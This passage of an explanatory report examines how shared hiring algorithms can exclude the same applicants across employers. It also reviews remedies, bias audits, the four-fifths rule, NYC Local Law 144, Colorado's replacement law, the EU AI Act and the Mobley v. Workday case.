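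Some public schools and medical schools already allocate places by lottery, and hospitals have used lotteries to allocate scarce COVID-19 treatments. But a lottery can't correct a biased score. If a model rates yellows too low, a weighted lottery gives them too low a chance at every employer, although some will still be selected.

Employers could also use different models, or one employer could choose at random among several equally accurate ones. This lowers accuracy only slightly if the models are equally good, but it helps only where they disagree. The ten LLMs that Bone and colleagues tested came from ten developers and still rejected many of the same people.

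Keeping employers' records separate can protect variety too, but in Gao and Bai's experiments it reduced managers' successes when one group really was better. A vendor could try to get some of the benefits of both separate and shared records by keeping its clients' results separate until each client had hired from every group. Gao and Bai didn't test this.

### Whether to hide group labels

People can't follow a convention based on a category they can't see, and Bruner's simulations suggest that even a modest rate of mistakes in identifying the category can stop such a convention from forming. Software makes categories harder to hide. After Cheng and colleagues removed names, titles and pronouns from biographies, their model still correctly predicted the original pronoun from the remaining words 68% of the time.

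Hiding group labels can also weaken a correction that relies on them. Li and colleagues reran their exploration algorithm without information about race, ethnicity or gender.

| | Share of applicants | Share of interviews, labels visible | Share of interviews, labels hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic | At most 13% | 24% | 14% |
| Asian | 57% | 43% | 63% |
| White | 30% | 33% | 23% |

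With labels visible, the algorithm gave Asian applicants smaller bonuses because the company already had a lot of data about them. It also gave them less credit than other groups for having attended a highly ranked school. With labels hidden, Asian applicants received larger bonuses for unusual details of their education and work history. Hiding the labels slightly lowered the estimated quality of the people selected.

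These figures can support either side of the dispute. Black and Hispanic applicants got more interviews when the algorithm could see the labels, and the company learned more about people it had rarely hired. But an Asian applicant could lose an interview because many other applicants were Asian, which is hard to justify to that person.

The strongest case for using group labels is that the same record can mean different things when people's circumstances differ. In Hu and Chen's model, a yellow worker with less education may be more able than a green worker with more, and a group-blind employer can't tell. But this argument works only if the employer knows how circumstances differ, and race is a crude measure of circumstances, since a rich yellow worker may have had better schooling than a poor green one.

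The right choice probably depends on where the gap comes from. In a salary negotiation, hiding the label removes the information that leads an employer to offer less. When people enter a profession, earlier barriers have already affected their records, so hiding the label doesn't remove those effects.

### Changing the convention itself

O'Connor argues that coordinated action and shifts in power do more to change unfair conventions than training people to be less biased. Li and colleagues cite research that partly supports her doubts about training. Exercises such as imagining another person's perspective can reduce bias in laboratory studies, but there is less evidence that they work in real organisations. Lasting changes in attitude seem to come from long contact between groups, such as shared housing or schooling, which employers can't easily arrange.

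In the demand game, yellows gain by asking for 5 only if more than 60% of greens stop asking for 7, so bias training that persuaded a third of greens would change nothing for yellows. A vendor whose software set pay offers for most employers could change enough offers at once, so in this case a shared system would make the convention easier to break.

Yellows could also act together, and they would need fewer people. If a share *y* of them insist on 5, a green who asks for 7 averages 7(1 − *y*), while a green who asks for 5 always gets 5. Once more than two-sevenths of yellows (about 29%) insist on 5, greens do better by asking for 5. Until greens adapt, each of those yellows gets nothing instead of 3, so they may need something like a strike fund.

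A shift in power can remove the need for coordination. If yellows get more than 3 when bargaining fails, each does better by asking for 5, even if every green still asks for 7. Better outside job offers or unemployment benefits could have this effect.

#### How large a committed minority has to be

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested whether a minority could overturn a convention among real people. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change*, they offered ten groups of 20 people money to agree on a linguistic norm. Once a group had agreed, people working with the researchers pushed for a different norm. These people failed when they made up less than 25% of the group and succeeded when they reached that share.

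This is close to the 29% in the demand game, but that figure is a share of yellows alone, so it is only about 14% of the whole population if the groups are the same size. It also depends on the payoffs. If the unequal split were 6–4, only one-sixth of yellows would have to hold out, because greens would gain less by demanding the larger share.

Centola and colleagues expect the tipping point to vary between settings, as it did among the AI agents in the naming game. Changing the norm in their experiment was easier than most real reforms, because participants lost nothing by switching once others had, and the people pushing for change were following the researchers' instructions. In the demand game, a green who moves from 7 to 5 loses 2 at every later meeting. Greens who foresee this may threaten the holdouts, hire other workers or wait until the holdouts run out of money. None of these responses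 were possible in the experiment, so changing pay or the division of housework could take a much larger minority.

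## What audits and anti-discrimination laws check

To detect opportunity gaps, the United States relies largely on anti-discrimination law and bias audits, which compare how a decision-maker treats different groups. The European Union is adding duties for organizations that build or use AI. The gaps these rules can reveal depend on whose decisions are measured and over what period.

### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

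US law recognizes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected category, such as race or sex. The employers in Coate and Loury's model do this when they accept greens with unclear test results but reject yellows with the same results. Disparate impact means using a rule that looks neutral but shuts out one group more than another without a good enough reason. The Supreme Court recognized it in Griggs v. Duke Power (1971). The company required a high school diploma and passing test scores for many jobs. These requirements disqualified far more Black than White applicants, and the company couldn't show that they predicted job performance.

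In a disparate-impact case, the applicants first show that a practice shuts out their group disproportionately. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. If that defense succeeds, the applicants can still win by identifying a less harmful alternative that the employer refused to adopt.

For the first step, federal guidelines from 1978 gave a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. An employer divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate to get an impact ratio, and a ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of disparate impact. If an employer selects 60 of 100 greens and 45 of 100 yellows, the ratio is 0.45/0.60, or 0.75. If it selected three more of the yellows, the ratio would be exactly 0.8 and the employer would pass. Courts also consider whether the difference could be due to chance, which matters a lot for small groups. If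 only ten yellows apply, a single decision can move the ratio from below 0.8 to above it.

The rule would flag the employers in Coate and Loury's example, since they promote 16% of yellows and 84% of greens, a ratio of 0.19. But a system that selects half of each group has a ratio of 1 even if it rejects qualified yellows at twice the rate of qualified greens. The ratio can also make a large difference in rejection rates look small when most people are selected. An employer that accepts 98% of greens and 80% of yellows passes with a ratio of 0.82, although it rejects yellows at ten times the rate of greens.

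A ratio of selection rates from a single year can't show how people responded to earlier decisions. Suppose an employer selects half of its green applicants and 40 of its 100 yellow applicants, a ratio of 0.8. Yellows hear that they do badly there, and only 40 apply the next year. If the employer selects 20 of them and still selects half of the greens, the ratio rises to 1, but half as many yellows are selected as the year before.

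Gaps at separate stages can compound too. If a college, an employer and a promotion committee each select yellows at 85% of the rate for greens, each passes the audit, but a yellow's chance of getting through all three stages is 61% of a green's.

### Ten employers that all pass

Suppose ten employers use software to choose whom to interview, and each selects 50% of greens and 42% of yellows. Every employer passes with a ratio of 0.84. The table shows what happens to people who apply to all ten.

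| | Greens | Yellows |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by each employer | 50% | 42% |
| Rejected by all ten, if employers decide independently | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Rejected by all ten, if employers share one model | 50% | 58% |

The ten audits would have identical results in the last two rows, because each measures only one employer's decisions. The law also does not give people a claim solely because every employer rejected them. If a shared model marks someone down for a gap in their employment history, that person has to show that the practice disadvantages a protected group, such as women or disabled people.

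### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 restricts employers' use of some hiring software. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, employers can't use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year and they have made information about the audit public and notified candidates. The department began enforcing the law in July 2023.

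According to AI Audits USA, an information site, the auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no pass mark and doesn't require an employer to act on a bad result. The law also leaves out age, so an audit wouldn't have to show the penalty for older applicants that Bone and colleagues found in all ten post-trained language models. An auditor may omit any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. In O'Connor and colleagues' simulation of overlapping disadvantages, Black women did worst but were only 1% of the population, so an auditor could have left them out.

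If a tool produces scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the overall median. This comparison can miss a gap among the highest scorers. Suppose 100 greens and 100 yellows apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio of the yellow rate to the green rate is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are green, the same ratio for interviews is 0.25.

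An employer can sometimes rely on an audit that pools data from several of a vendor's clients. In the pymetrics data, such pooling hid racial gaps in some positions.

Few employers seem to have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), student investigators checked 391 employers' websites and found audit reports for only 18. The rest may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace or outweigh human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs qualify.

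The city has done little to check those decisions. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller examined 32 companies the department had already reviewed and found 17 possible violations, while the department had found one. In a December 2025 audit, the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt note in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has agreed to adopt most of the recommendations.

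### Colorado drops its duty to prevent discrimination

In 2024, Colorado passed a broader law that would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but the state replaced it before it took effect. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the new law, signed on May 14, 2026, eliminates that duty. It applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it.

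Colorado's new law mainly requires companies to inform individuals. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), companies must tell people when software materially influences an important decision about them, and explain the software's role within 30 days if the decision goes against them. People can then correct false personal data and ask a human to reconsider. The law covers education, employment, housing, lending and several other areas, but not policing or criminal sentencing.

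The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* doesn't require anyone to compare groups. A company has to offer human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the right to correct data doesn't cover predictions or scores. The law also excludes advertising and search, so a job platform that steers women towards care work might argue that it makes no decision the law covers. The legislature gave the state's law department $46,190 for the first year, based on an estimate that the work would take two-fifths of one employee's time.

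One provision could still help people detect systemic exclusion by letting rejected applicants ask for the name, version and developer of the software. Someone rejected by ten employers could therefore discover that all ten had used the same version, but they would have to make the requests and compare the answers themselves. The employers must also keep records, which may include version numbers, for at least three years.

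### The EU AI Act and feedback loops

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. *High-risk AI systems*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists eight sensitive areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and the administration of justice. The European Commission gives the example of a system that recommends candidates to employers and vacancies to jobseekers, which is high-risk because it influences who gets referred for which jobs. The Act therefore covers the kind of steering that Colorado's law may miss.

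The Act also addresses feedback loops. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, developers must examine their data for bias, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release must also eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs feed back into the system.

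This duty fits predictive policing well, because a developer can check whether patrols produced the records. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes feedback loops as one cause of distribution shift, where the data a system receives in use differ from the data used to train and test it. But a developer who monitors only for falling accuracy could miss behavioural confirmation, because it makes predictions more accurate.

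Most of these duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the eight sensitive areas. The table is current as of December 2026.

| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Enforced since July 2023 |
| Colorado's 2024 AI Act | Repealed before it took effect |
| Colorado's replacement law | Applies from January 1, 2027, unless a court delays it |
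| EU bans on certain AI practices | Most apply since February 2025 |
| EU duties for high-risk hiring, education and justice systems | Apply from December 2, 2027 |

The bans already in force include inferring emotions in workplaces and schools, with a few exceptions, and using only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The second ban concerns predictions about people, so it generally wouldn't cover software like PredPol, which predicts where crimes will happen.

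The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows the main duties taking effect in stages until August 2028. A private employer's screening tool already in use by December 2, 2027 is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Public authorities have until August 2, 2030 to make high-risk systems comply. The exemption for older tools could be a serious weakness for applicants, because a model that rejects capable people will keep rejecting them if it never changes.

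Even once the duties apply, most will cover one system at a time. Public bodies will have to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, but most private employers won't. The Act has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule and doesn't require anyone to count how many people several systems reject together.

### The US federal retreat

In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, then decided that by the end of September it would close pending complaints based only on disparate impact. In December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organizations that receive its funding.

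The order doesn't repeal the law on hiring. Congress wrote disparate impact into the main employment discrimination statute in 1991, so applicants can still sue employers. But since a 2001 Supreme Court decision, private citizens haven't been able to sue police departments or courts over disparate impact under the Justice Department's funding rules, so only the federal government could enforce those rules.

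Applicants are also less able than an agency to find a pattern. A rejected applicant knows only about decisions on their own applications, perhaps one or perhaps a hundred. The EEOC can demand an employer's records for every applicant and investigate many employers at once.

Some states have moved in the other direction. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one. California rules in force since October 2025 apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated systems and require employers to keep related records for four years. New Jersey issued detailed disparate-impact rules in December 2025. The same month, Trump signed another order, in which he directed federal officials to challenge state AI laws and criticized Colorado's original act by name. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler,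 that act had drawn a federal legal challenge and heavy industry criticism before Colorado replaced it.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools and that all of them rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Workday denies that its tools discriminate and says its customers control their own hiring decisions.

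Employment discrimination law mainly covers employers, and Workday wasn't the employer for any of these jobs. In July 2024, a federal judge in California allowed Mobley's disparate-impact claims to continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. Mobley alleges that Workday's tools reject some candidates and recommend others, which would mean employers had delegated part of a traditional hiring task to Workday. The judge reasoned that if agents weren't covered, employers could escape liability by delegating that task to a vendor. She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination and rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency.

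In May 2025, the judge provisionally let the age discrimination claim proceed as a collective action, which means other applicants aged 40 or over can be told about the case and join it. Workday objected that the applicants differed too much in their qualifications and in the jobs they wanted. The judge held that they shared the central question of whether Workday's recommendation system disadvantaged older applicants. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the relevant period. In July 2025, the judge extended the collective to applicants screened with HiredScore, a tool Workday had acquired. The judge did not decide in any of these rulings whether the software discriminated.

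A case against a vendor can cover applicants to all its clients, while a case against one employer covers only that employer's applicants. A victory against the vendor could change the software for all its clients, rather than just one company's hiring. The vendor may also be the only organization with records of what happened to the same person at many employers.

Suing a vendor has a drawback too, because an average over all its clients could look fair even if some clients' models shut out older applicants. Clients can choose different settings, and a vendor may build a separate model for each client, as pymetrics did. The lawyers would therefore need results for each model as well as the total.

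Colorado's new law requires courts hearing discrimination cases under state law to divide fault between the software's developer and the company using it. Neither can use their contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other. The developer is responsible only for uses it intended, advertised or agreed to.

### What a bias audit leaves out

Narayanan argues that bias audits have become a ritual that distracts from whether hiring tools work. As far as he knew, no vendor of machine-learning hiring tools had let outsiders test whether its scores predicted job performance. He describes how journalists tested Retorio, a tool that scored applicants from videos. The same video scored much higher when they digitally added a bookshelf or glasses.

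A tool that scored people at random would usually pass a bias audit, because average scores would be similar across groups. But if many employers used the same random scores, they would all reject the same capable people. In a disparate-impact case, courts consider whether a practice is job-related only after the applicants have shown a gap between groups. New York's audits do not check whether a tool is job-related.

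Narayanan also points out that employers mostly use such tools for poorly paid work, for example in shops and call centers, and seldom to hire the psychologists and engineers who build them. Comparing groups within one system can't show this difference, because applicants for the better-paid jobs aren't in it. He wants researchers to study the whole organization that makes the decisions, including its staff, its appeals process and how people respond. He also thinks the size of an acceptable gap is a political question that no formula can settle. For example, there is no statistical reason for the four-fifths rule to treat a ratio of 0.79 as evidence but not 0.80.

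The case for bias audits is that they are easy to run and can start now. An employer needs only its own selection records and its applicants' demographic categories, while a test of job performance takes months and gives no results for rejected applicants. Narayanan concedes that bias is easier to measure in a centralized automated system than in scattered human decisions. He also gives examples of public attention to bias leading to changes. Amazon scrapped a CV screener that disadvantaged women, and a UK police force changed a risk tool over concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer neighborhoods.

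He doesn't claim that audits make things worse overall, and says it is hard to test whether small improvements delay deeper reform. A bias audit therefore seems worth having as a minimum, as long as someone checks that employers do it and nobody treats a pass as proof that the tool works. New York's experience suggests that checking on employers is already difficult.

### Measuring a whole market

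Bommasani and colleagues' analysis of pymetrics offers a model for a wider audit. An auditor would count the applicants whom every employer rejected, compare that number with the number expected if employers decided independently, and repeat the comparison for each group.

This requires a way to match each person's records across employers, along with the person's social categories, the result and date of each application, and the software version. A large vendor already has much of this, but even its samples can be too small. Of the pymetrics applicants who had applied to exactly ten positions, only about 21 got no recommendation. If a tenth of them belonged to a minority, that would be about two people, far too few to compare with any other group. An auditor could pool data from several vendors or, as Bommasani and colleagues did, run many models on the same sample of applicants.

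Auditors would also have to repeat their measurements as people responded to the software. An annual audit could report the number of applicants from each group alongside their selection rates, to help show when the ratio between those rates had improved because people in rejected groups had stopped applying. Auditors could follow the same people from training to hiring and promotion to see whether small gaps at each stage added up. To learn whether the software had caused a change, they would still need a comparison, such as applicants employers screened without it.

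Privacy law complicates this work. The EU's 2026 amendments let more companies use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect bias, especially where a system's outputs affect its later inputs. But the companies may not share those data and must delete them once they have corrected the bias. An employer could therefore check its own system but couldn't use this permission to combine its applicants' ethnicity data with another employer's records. A national statistics office might avoid the problem if it had separate legal authority to collect such data directly from people and link them to coded application results. Employers wouldn't need to see one another's data, and the office could publish only totals for each group.
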